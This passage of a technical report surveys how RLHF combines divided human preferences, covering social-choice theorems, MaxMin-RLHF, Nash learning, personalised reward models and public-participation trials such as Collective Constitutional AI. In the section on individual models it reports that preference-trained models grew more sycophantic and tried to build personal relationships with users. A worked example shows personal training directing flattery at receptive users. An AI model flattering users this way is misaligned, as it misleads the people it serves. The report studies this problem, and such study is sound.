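The guarantee depends on how well similarity is measured. Two medical answers that differ only by the word "not" may be measured as similar, though raters would judge them very differently. The weights also favour responses that are unlike the others, which may be original or nonsensical.

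### Unanimous preferences that the reward model reverses

An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit never reverses a preference that every rater shares, if each rater has a consistent ranking. Real reward models are restricted, because the same parameters must score every response. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest restricted case, where a response's score is a weighted sum of its known features. They prove that such a model can rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first.

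A small invented example shows how this can happen. All 100 raters like courtesy, but 60 like detail and 40 dislike it. They rank four responses as follows:

| Response | Detail | Courtesy | Rank for the 60 | Rank for the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0.01 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Everyone prefers C to D, because C is slightly more courteous. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives detail a weight of about 0.13 and courtesy a weight of about −0.07, so it ranks D above C. On detail alone, B would score three quarters as high as A, but its win rates fit a score only about three fifths as high. The model can only lower B's score by giving courtesy a negative weight. The comparison between C and D favours a positive weight, but its effect is too small to change the result because the two responses are almost identical.

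The proof by Ge and colleagues relies on a similar pair of nearly identical responses, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes as differing by a "vanishing perturbation". Getting such a pair wrong would hardly matter by itself, but a policy optimised against the wrong weight would become less courteous even though every rater wanted it to be more courteous.

The theorem covers a broad class of convex losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss. Models trained with these losses can also fail to return a ranking that a majority supports on every pair. Using only the majority's preference on each pair fixes this, but the models can still violate Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues therefore designed a rule that satisfies both conditions, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality.

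These proofs assume fixed features and complete rankings, whereas developers usually train the whole network on scattered comparisons. According to Halpern and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy's *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) shows that the failure also occurs with richer reward models. Both results prove that failures exist but don't establish how common they are. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for linear rewards that violates the two conditions less often than Bradley–Terry on synthetic and real preference data.

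### How strongly people care

A rater's choice between two responses shows which one they prefer but gives little information about how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and would rather see something else, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. If 80% of students lose 1 point of utility from seeing the information and 20% gain 10 points, showing it raises average utility by 1.2 points, even though 80% of students would vote against it.

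Collecting more comparisons does not reveal which response has the higher average score. Suppose each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own scores. If 9 raters in 100 value A 5 points above B, and the other 91 value B 0.2 points above A, then A wins almost exactly half of the comparisons, although its average score is 0.27 higher. If the two names are swapped, B's average is higher by the same amount, but A still wins about half the time, as it would if every rater were indifferent. No algorithm can use the win rate to distinguish these populations. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with two raters and two responses, an estimate of the average scores can be wrong by any amount.

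Ordinary variation between people does less damage. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit ranks responses by average utility if individual deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every response and are independent between responses. Problems arise when a particular response matters enormously to a few people, as with the grant. Giving less weight to extreme preferences can also help, because a system that always followed the most intense minority could be dangerous.

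### The cost to average welfare

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility can be lost because this information is missing. They give each rater a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and assume the rater prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(x) - u(y)))$. The number η measures how reliably raters choose the response they value more. (The paper calls it β, but this report uses β for the KL coefficient.) The distortion of a method is the highest average utility any policy could reach, divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means the method may achieve only half the highest possible average utility.

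If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

when there are many possible responses. Without a KL penalty, RLHF simply picks the Borda winner, and its distortion is at most $D(\eta)^2$. The table gives both numbers for raters of different reliability.

| How often a rater picks the best possible response over the worst | η | Unavoidable distortion | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL penalty |
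|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 88% | 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.5 | 12 |

More reliable raters make the worst case worse. Someone who is nearly indifferent chooses almost at random, so small differences in utility show up as small differences in win rates. But once a rater picks a response 99% of the time, a stronger preference hardly changes the data. The proof of the lower limit uses a small minority that values one response at 1 and the rest at 0, while everyone else slightly prefers the others. The group sizes are chosen so that every comparison is a tie. The minority's favourite then has $D(\eta)$ times the average utility of any other response, but it can't be identified from the data.

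With a KL penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in η. Suppose most people love response C, like A a little and get nothing from B, while a tiny minority cares only about B. The base policy almost never produces C, so the trained policy mostly chooses between A and B. But almost all the comparisons involve C, so the scores of A and B depend on how often each is preferred to C, which is rare for both. At η = 10, a minority of 2 in 10,000 can give B the higher score if A and B are rarely compared directly. The policy then favours B, although A's average utility is about 500 times higher.

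Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace this exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses that raters compared and those that the base policy produces. They analyse a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards. In a representative case, its distortion grows roughly in proportion to η times the mismatch, measured on a log scale. With no mismatch, RLHF is within a constant factor of the best possible method. This result greatly weakens the case against RLHF as a way of raising average utility. But developers face a dilemma, because sampling the compared responses from the base policy avoids the mismatch but, as Zhang and colleagues found, leaves out whole ranges of values.

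Gölz and colleagues point out that their results without a KL penalty also apply to Chatbot Arena, which fits Bradley–Terry scores to votes from users with different needs. The top-ranked model may be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, which can affect the ranking.

### Majority cycles and Nash learning

Sometimes the majority preferences of a group go round in a circle, even though each person is consistent. Suppose 100 raters form three groups:

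| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | A | B |

Suppose 65% of raters prefer response A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Whichever response a policy gives, a majority prefers another. A reward model has to break this cycle, and here it ranks B first, with a summed win rate of 1.10 against 1.05 for A, even though most raters prefer A to B.

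A maximal lottery assigns each response a probability instead of picking a single winner. It is a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average when one response is drawn from each and the raters vote between them. In this example, it gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Against this mix, A meets B 20% of the time and wins by 30 points, and meets C 30% of the time and loses by 20 points. These cancel out, so A's average margin is zero, and the same is true for B and C.

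Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the same idea to language models. It treats training as a game between two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, where each tries to produce the response that raters prefer:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

In practice, the policy trains against versions of itself, with a KL penalty that keeps both players near the base policy. This removes the need for a single score per response, but it still requires a model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer.

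Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has the lowest distortion any method can guarantee from one comparison per rater, $D(\eta)$. The proof is short:

1. The game is symmetric, so the winning policy beats or ties with every policy the KL limit allows. That includes the policy with the highest average utility.
2. For utilities between 0 and 1, a straight-line bound on the logistic curve gives $P(x \succ y) - \tfrac{1}{2} \le \eta\big(\tfrac{1}{4}u(x) - \ell\,u(y)\big)$, where $\ell = (\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac{1}{2})/\eta$.
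3. Take $x$ from the Nash policy and $y$ from the best policy, and average over raters. By step 1 the left-hand side is at least zero, so the best policy's average utility is at most $1/(4\ell)$ times that of the Nash policy, and $1/(4\ell) = D(\eta)$.

Unlike the results for RLHF, the guarantee for Nash learning holds for any base policy and any way of choosing the pairs to compare. If raters pick the best response over the worst 99% of the time, Nash learning achieves at least 43% of the highest possible average utility.

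Nash learning does not protect minorities, however. With two fixed camps of 73 and 27 raters, the maximal lottery gives the larger camp's answer every time, while RLHF at β = 0.25 gives it 98% of the time. The lottery mixes responses only when majorities conflict. Exact duplicates do not affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can, no matter how similar they are.

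A developer who knows which groups people belong to can give different groups different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the Nash guarantee to many groups at once, even when the groups overlap and each person makes one comparison. They compare the policy's performance in each group with that of the best single mix of responses for that group. The number of raters required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but a group half the size requires about twice as many raters overall. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, their method had an average distortion of 1.08 in the worst-served group, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. If group membership is unrelated to people's tastes, the old limit still applies.

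### What richer questions recover

Many of these limits come from asking each rater only one question. A second question can distinguish a mild 73% preference that everyone shares from a split between two fixed camps. If everyone shares the mild preference and answers independently each time, a rater asked twice would give the same answer 61% of the time, while a member of a fixed camp would always give the same answer.

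Halpern and colleagues review proofs that generalise this idea. Under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how many people hold each set of preferences. Asking people to choose the best of three responses can also work, under other assumptions. The time people take to answer may carry information about how much they care.

A developer who knows the full distribution can pursue goals other than the highest average. Suppose one response gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half of them 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but a developer who maximises the product of people's utilities would choose the first, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

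These methods require developers to record which answers came from the same person, whereas standard reward modelling pools answers anonymously. Real raters are also less consistent than the models assume, and the inconsistencies that Ghafouri and colleagues found in existing datasets could make a careless rater look like one with a mild preference. Asking people for their utilities directly would avoid having to infer them, but people use rating scales differently and can exaggerate.

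### Raters who misreport

Raters who understand how a developer combines their answers may be able to gain influence by lying. In the example with 55 and 45 raters, the larger group wants A but gets B. If 36 of its members falsely claim to prefer C to B but answer truthfully about A, B's summed win rate falls from 1.45 to 1.09, just below A's 1.10, and A wins.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting. Buening and colleagues (2025) studied raters who manipulate their comparisons during RLHF and proposed an approximately strategyproof method called the median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). A median helps because exaggeration has little effect on it. Suppose five people want a feature to have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The person who wants 5 can raise the mean from 3 to 22 by asking for 100, but the median stays at 3.

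Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about ordinary RLHF. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features and that the model chooses between two options at a time. They summarise a model by its impact, the average effect of its choices on each feature, because anyone's welfare is a weighted sum of these effects. If raters choose without error and the questions in training match those in use, pooled RLHF has the same impact as drawing a rater at random for each question and following that rater's choice. Lying can then only hurt the liar, so pooled RLHF is strategyproof under these conditions.

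This is consistent with the example of the 36 liars. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the model keeps choosing in proportion to its predicted preferences, so a 55–45 split stays roughly 55–45. In the example, the policy gives the highest-scoring response most or all of the time, so raters can gain by lying. Strong optimisation therefore both exaggerates the majority's view and encourages dishonest ratings.

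Drawing raters at random can also lower average welfare. If a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else leans slightly the other way, the random rater will usually choose against the few. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this loss has no limit in the worst case. They found much smaller losses in real data on kidney allocation, food donations, moral dilemmas and language model responses, because the data did not contain such extreme patterns.

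In the language model data, which came from 2,387 raters in Community Alignment, pooled RLHF left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random. So did selecting raters at random and maximising average welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise average welfare while setting a minimum level for everyone. This gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. The minimum protected everyone in the dataset, but raising it lowered average welfare, mostly because of a few people whose preferences conflicted with those of the rest.

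### The case for social choice theory and its limits

In a 2024 position paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued that developers should use social choice theory to decide how to combine people's judgements. Procaccia and colleagues say the paper proposed several research directions and predicted the problem with duplicates, because voting theorists already knew that the Borda count had it. Ge and colleagues add that when raters have different values, and not just noisy views of one truth, developers should judge a rule by whether it treats people acceptably.

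The strongest reason to accept this argument is that developers must use some rule. The theory describes what each rule does but does not determine which one to use. The table shows the results of four rules in three of the examples above.

| Rule | 55 rank A, B, C; 45 rank B, C, A | Majority cycle (40, 35, 25) | Two camps (73 for A, 27 for B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | B | B | A |
| Copeland | A | Three-way tie | A |
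| Maximal lottery | A | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | A |
| Random rater | A 55%, B 45% | A 40%, B 35%, C 25% | A 73%, B 27% |

Each answer in the first column has a reasonable defence. B offends nobody, A has majority support, and the random draw gives each group its share. Choosing between them requires deciding what is fair for that kind of question. None of the four rewards agreement between people who usually disagree, which is the purpose of bridging.

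The theorems also leave out much of what happens in training. Voting theory usually starts with a fixed list of options, whereas a language model can produce endless responses to prompts that no rater has seen. Halpern and colleagues stress that a reward model with good properties may not produce a policy with those properties, because optimisation can magnify small errors. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that universal guarantees can be too pessimistic, because they exclude rules that work well on realistic data, and too optimistic if people start behaving strategically or the data changes. The dispute over distortion illustrates the excessive pessimism, since RLHF's exponential losses depended on a mismatch that developers can reduce.

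The analysis by Wojtowicz and colleagues has similar limits. Its guarantees cover only preferences that the chosen features can express, and a developer must know roughly which questions users will ask. Someone must also set the welfare floors and decide how much weight each person gets. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that this concentrates power, but point out that the choice of raters in ordinary RLHF already sets those weights, usually without anyone stating them.

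## Training experiments with divided groups of raters

Researchers have trained models with several methods that set these weights openly. Some protect the worst-off group, some record how much people's scores for a response vary, some match the model's answers to the shares of opinion in the population, and some tailor the model to each person. Most of the experiments used small models and simulated raters, so they provide evidence that the algorithms work, but weaker evidence that real groups would be happier with the results.

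### A 70–30 split

Suppose 70% of raters always want a concise answer and the other 30% always want a detailed one. Each rater scores an answer 1 if it has the style they want and 0 if it doesn't. The base policy uses each style half the time.

Ordinary RLHF pools both groups' comparisons. Concise answers win 70% of them, which gives a reward gap of 0.85, and at β = 0.25 the trained policy gives concise answers 97% of the time. Maximin maximises the average score of whichever group is worse off. If a share $p$ of answers is concise, the two groups score $p$ and $1-p$, and the lower score is highest when $p$ is 50%, regardless of the groups' sizes. Proportional matching makes each style's share of answers equal to its share of supporters.

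| Method | Concise answers | Detailed answers | People who get the style they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging (RLHF, β = 0.25) | 97% | 3% | 69% |
| Nash learning, no KL penalty | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Maximin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Proportional matching | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| A separate policy for each group | 70% | 30% | 100% |

The last two rows have the same mix of answers, but proportional matching assigns them at random, so it gives many people the wrong one. A model's overall mix of answers therefore does not show whether it serves anyone well.

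If a medium-length compromise answer is added that is worth 0.6 to everybody, maximin without a KL penalty always chooses it, because both groups then get 0.6 instead of 0.5. Averaging still favours the concise answer. Exact proportional matching never produces the compromise, because no one ranks it first.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned maximin into a training method. It needs a reward model for each group, but datasets rarely record who belongs to which group. The method therefore infers the groups from the choices that each rater made:

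1. Start with a fixed number of reward models, such as two.
2. Assign each rater to the model that makes that rater's recorded choices most probable.
3. Retrain each model on the comparisons of the raters assigned to it.
4. Repeat until the assignments stop changing.

Policy training then alternates between finding the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and making a PPO update, with the usual KL penalty, to increase that group's reward.

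In the first experiment, the team trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write film reviews. Of the invented raters, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin produced ones that were positive and short. A good compromise was available because these preferences are compatible, unlike those in the 70–30 example.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 simulated raters in three pairs of groups with opposed preferences. The inference procedure sorted every rater correctly after four rounds. GPT-4 then judged how often each trained policy beat the original model on 50 prompts. The table gives the win rates for the first and second group in each pair. In the last column, the first group had ten times as many raters as the second.

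| Pair | MaxMin | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| 2 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| 3 | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

MaxMin beats the 10:1 models by 10 to 15 points for the smaller group. However, MaxMin's rewards were learned from evenly split raters, so the middle column is the fairer comparison, and there the second group gains only 2 to 8 points. With 50 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the gain is believable only because it appears in all three pairs.

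MaxMin works less well when the minority is small, because that group's reward model has little data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film review experiment with different group sizes and found that the minority had to make up about 20% of the raters before it came close to parity. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, a 1% minority contributes 100. Since errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, its reward model's errors would be about ten times larger than those of a model trained on the full set.

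Their alternative trains a shared layer on everyone's comparisons and adds a small separate output for each group, so that the minority benefits from what the groups have in common. They tested it on school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The invented majority mostly wanted brevity, the minority mostly wanted step-by-step explanation, and both gave some weight to correct answers. With a 5% minority, the minority's average score was 0.29 with the shared layer and 0.14 with MaxMin, compared with 0.42 for a policy trained on the true rewards. With a 15% minority, MaxMin did better, scoring 0.32 against 0.28 for the shared layer. Sharing seems to help when data is scarce, but it can obscure real differences between groups once there is enough data to learn them separately.

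Another problem with maximin is that it compares scores between groups, but Bradley–Terry fitting leaves the zero point of each reward model arbitrary, and more data cannot fix this. If the minority's scores in the 70–30 example were all 0.5 higher, the group's choices would be the same, yet maximin would make 75% of answers concise instead of 50%. Developers therefore have to choose a common scale, and their choice determines which group counts as worst off. According to *MPO* (2025), balancing competing objectives also makes training unstable, and training several reward models takes a lot of computation.

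### Learning a spread of scores

Distributional preference learning does not sort raters into groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed it as a way to detect disagreement that a single score hides. In one version, the reward model gives each response $y$ a mean score $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $s(y)$. The chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y_1)-\mu(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2+s(y_2)^2}}\right),$$

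where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training chooses the means and deviations that make the recorded choices most probable. A second version gives each response a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores. In both, a wide spread is a sign that something missing from the data, such as the rater's identity, affects how people judge the response.

The team tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The two groups followed different instructions but did not necessarily hold different values. Their prompts also differed so much that a model could predict from the prompt which instruction applied. The team therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction.

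The reward models, built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, detected the conflict. In the first version, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

They then used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response. The cautious variants in the table score each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution instead of its average.

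| Reward model trained on the combined data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both new models, which learned the spread, did worse than the standard one until the team added caution. The best variant then cut the failures from 47 pairs to 25 but lost 2 points of accuracy. The team did not train a policy against these scores, so it is unclear whether the benefit would survive optimisation.

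Caution suits questions of safety because one serious objection may be enough reason to reject a response, but it would give small groups something close to a veto on questions of taste or politics. In the 70–30 example, it would rule out both styles equally and leave the compromise as the choice. The model also treats the scores of two responses as independent, so it can learn that both styles are divisive but not that the people who like one dislike the other.

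### Matching the shares of opinion

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim to give each response a probability close to the share of people who rank it first. Comparisons do not reveal that share, but they do limit it. Anyone who ranks a response first will choose it in every comparison, so the share cannot exceed the response's worst result against any other response. The algorithm has three steps:

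1. Estimate how often people prefer each response to each other one.
2. For each response $i$, find its lowest win rate, $u_i$.
3. Give it the probability $u_i / \sum_j u_j$.

With only the two styles, the lowest win rates are 0.7 for the concise answer and 0.3 for the detailed one, so the policy matches the population exactly. When the medium-length answer is added, it beats the detailed answer 70% of the time but the concise one only 30% of the time, so its lowest win rate is 0.3. The policy then gives 54% concise, 23% detailed and 23% medium answers, even though nobody ranks the medium one first. The algorithm cannot infer that from the win rates, because the same rates could come from a population in which 30% rank the medium answer first and nobody ranks the detailed one first.

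An extra setting lets developers shift the policy towards the response with the highest $u_i$. Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured how often people would prefer the policy's film to a random one, and how well the policy served the worst-served group, defined by favourite film. A value of 0.5 on the second measure means that this group's favourite got half the probability proportional to the group's size. RLHF won 78% of the time but scored 0 on the second measure, because it always recommends the same film. The fully proportional policy won 60% of the time and scored 0.49. Groups that misreported their preferences raised their favourite's probability by 6 percentage points on average under RLHF, but by less than 0.1 points under a nearly proportional version.

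The film rankings came from real people, but the task did not involve a language model. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter model, the benefit was much smaller on realistic prompts. GPT-4.1 simulated groups that differed in the expertise or style they preferred. Compared with DPO, proportional training raised the worst-served group's measure from 0.13 to 0.14 for expertise and from 0.38 to 0.50 for style, and win rates fell by less than 1 point. Kim and colleagues attribute the weak effect partly to noise from also using GPT-4.1 to classify which group each answer suited.

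Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use several reward models instead. They call a weighted set of reward models pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses, the total weight of the models that score the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it. In the 70–30 example, a model that scores concise answers higher, with weight 0.7, and one that scores detailed answers higher, with weight 0.3, would together be perfectly calibrated.

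Training requires several raters for each pair of responses, but no record of who made which choice. The first reward model learns to predict the share of raters who chose each response. Each later model trains on the remaining error, and the procedure then readjusts all the weights. The team trained sets of eight models, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on four datasets, three of them with human raters. Two to four models were often enough to match the raters' split better than any single model that always favors the majority's choice, and the gains diminished after about six models.

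That test is fairly easy to pass, since an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 70–30 split correctly. A calibrated set has the advantage that each of its models can train a separate policy, which can preserve the split during optimisation. Developers could then show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick one at random with probability proportional to its weight. The team had each reward model rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed between models, but did not train the policies.

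*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of 70 works, distinguishes three goals: covering a range of views, adapting to a chosen view, and matching a population's distribution of views. It warns against mistaking variation for faithful representation. Models could vary widely without any of them reflecting what a real group wants.

### Nash learning in practice

In Munos and colleagues' version of Nash learning, each training step samples one response from the current policy and another from a blend of that policy and the base policy. The update makes the policy's response more likely if the preference model predicts that people would choose it over the other. Training against the blend stops the policy from continually adjusting to its own latest changes.

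Kim and colleagues also tested Nash learning in their film experiment. Its choices beat a random film 77% of the time, about as often as RLHF's. In this test, Nash learning was no fairer to minorities than RLHF, as both scored 0 for the worst-served group, but it was harder to manipulate. Groups gained about 1 percentage point from lying, compared with 6 under RLHF.

### Models for individuals

In none of these experiments did the people who disagreed go on to judge a policy trained on their disagreement. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran that test. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated models for the PRISM dataset two years earlier, and each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. All were based on Llama 3.1, mostly the version with 8 billion parameters:

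- a generic model with no further training
- a model trained with DPO on everyone's pooled ratings
- a model trained on the same ratings but with a personal component for each user
- a generic model whose prompt described the user

The personal component consists of ten learned vectors, which the system places before the user's prompt. Each user's vectors are a mixture of vectors that all users share, so people who have given few ratings still benefit from other people's data. The training objective is an average of two DPO losses, with weights that the developer chooses. One loss uses the user's own vectors, and the other uses generic vectors intended for new users.

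The table shows how participants judged the four models.

| Model | Chosen as best after one response | Rating out of 100, compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on a diverse group's ratings. The personal component added only about 1.5 points out of 100, and after a full conversation people were not significantly more likely to rank the personal model first. Outdated preferences are probably not the main reason the gain was so small, since 92% of participants agreed that their written preferences from two years earlier still applied. Most people, though, had contributed at most a few dozen ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues add that personal methods rely on the rater having a preference to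 learn, which is not always the case.

Response length also affected the results. The trained models wrote longer responses, and each extra 100 characters in the first response raised its odds of being chosen by 57%. After a correction for length, the personal model kept a significant lead over the generic one, but the pooled model lost much of its lead. The prompted model did badly largely because its responses were short, so its poor result is weak evidence against describing users in prompts.

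The two trained models were more flattering than the two untrained ones. Another language model graded them on a 10-point scale, and sycophancy rose by 0.5 and attempts to build a personal relationship with the user rose by 0.6. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.3 points higher. The team compared the trained models as a group with the untrained ones, so the result shows that preference training increased flattery, but not that personal training increased it more than pooled training.

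There is still reason to expect personal training to be riskier. Suppose half of users favour agreement with their mistakes by a reward gap of 1, the other half favour correction by the same amount, and the base policy agrees 30% of the time. In pooled training, these preferences cancel out and agreement stays at 30%. With personal training at β = 0.25, the model agrees with the first half 96% of the time and with the second half 1% of the time. Average agreement rises to 48%, and nearly all of it goes to the users most receptive to flattery.

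Larger reward models are not reliably better at predicting individual tastes. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a reward model with 7 billion parameters scored higher than a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family in all three subject areas, including 75% to 67% on questions about society and culture.

### Simulated raters and societies

Experiments with real people are slow and expensive, so many of these studies used language models as raters. In 2023, Ruibo Liu and colleagues went further and simulated a small society of language model agents. One agent drafts an answer, others rate and comment on it, and the first agent revises it. Another model then trains on the drafts, ratings and revisions. Since every judgement comes from a language model, the simulation can only include disagreements that its models already express.

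Kirk and colleagues tested how well simulated people match real ones by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o in the role of each participant. GPT-4o received the person's demographic details, stated preferences and description of their values. In one version it ranked the four conversations the real person had held, and in the other it had conversations of its own.

The simulation worked well for the group as a whole, where the models' overall scores correlated with the human ones at 0.98 or higher. It was much worse for individuals. GPT-4o picked the person's favourite model 40% of the time when it read the real conversations and 32% when it held its own conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. The simulated users were also more alike than real people, discussed different topics from them and were more influenced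 by the order in which the models appeared.

The version given the real conversations also ranked the pooled model above the personal one, reversing the small difference that the experiment was designed to measure. A newer model might do better than GPT-4o, but this is still a reason for caution about the MaxMin and proportional results. In those experiments, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 simulated groups with clear, opposed instructions, while real groups are less consistent and harder to tell apart.

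Developers can also combine AI and human labels. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model label most comparisons and used human labels where they should improve people's welfare most. In one setting, the method gave priority to a chosen group and to people whom the simulation represented poorly. There, training on AI labels alone predicted people's preferences less well than training on true labels alone, and using human labels for 20% of the comparisons closed 75–86% of that gap. The tests used four role-play datasets, so the reduction in human labeling may differ for other kinds of conversation.

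## Trials of public participation in setting model behaviour

Three projects have asked members of the public what a model should aim for, instead of relying on hired or simulated raters. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, gathered principles from Americans and trained a chatbot on them. Google DeepMind trained a model, the Habermas Machine, to write statements that people with opposing political views could endorse. OpenAI compared people's preferences with its Model Spec and revised the document.

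Only the first project tested a chatbot trained on the public's principles. DeepMind measured whether participants approved of the statements and whether their views changed. OpenAI reported changes to its written rules but no test of a model trained on them.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic wrote the original constitution for its Claude models itself, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. To find out what the public would choose, Huang, Liao and colleagues (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024) recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but the company's tools did not allow matching by race. The team screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

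Participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. They had to vote on about 30 statements before adding their own. The team supplied 21 starting statements, seven based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants then contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and ideas that training could not put into effect, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

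Polis sorted the participants by their voting patterns into two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The team then scored each statement $s$ by its group-aware consensus, which multiplies the rates of agreement in the groups:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

In this simple form of bridging, a statement scores only 0.38 if 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with it, even though about three quarters of all participants support it. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74.

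The team kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. They then merged overlapping statements and turned each into an instruction for comparing two responses. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The developers controlled much of the process, including the opening statements, the moderation, the cut-off and the final wording. Huang and colleagues reply that the opening statements probably made little difference among 275 statements, that several people merged statements independently, and that they changed the wording as little as possible. They made the new constitution the same length as the existing one to keep the two models comparable and to make training less likely to go wrong. They also published the votes and their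 code so that others can try different choices.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) objects that the process has no formal guarantees and does not use established results from social choice theory. The formula does guarantee that, with a cut-off of 0.723, no statement can pass without the support of at least 72% of every group. But the result depends on how many groups the software finds. The statement with 86% support in every group passes with two groups, but with three it would score 0.64 and fail.

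*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. The formula stops either of the two groups from outvoting the other, but it does not protect a minority spread across both. If 14% of each group reject a principle, the principle can still pass and govern how the model treats those people.

### The public's principles and the model trained on them

About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. More than half of its principles encouraged good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's focused more on avoiding bad behaviour.

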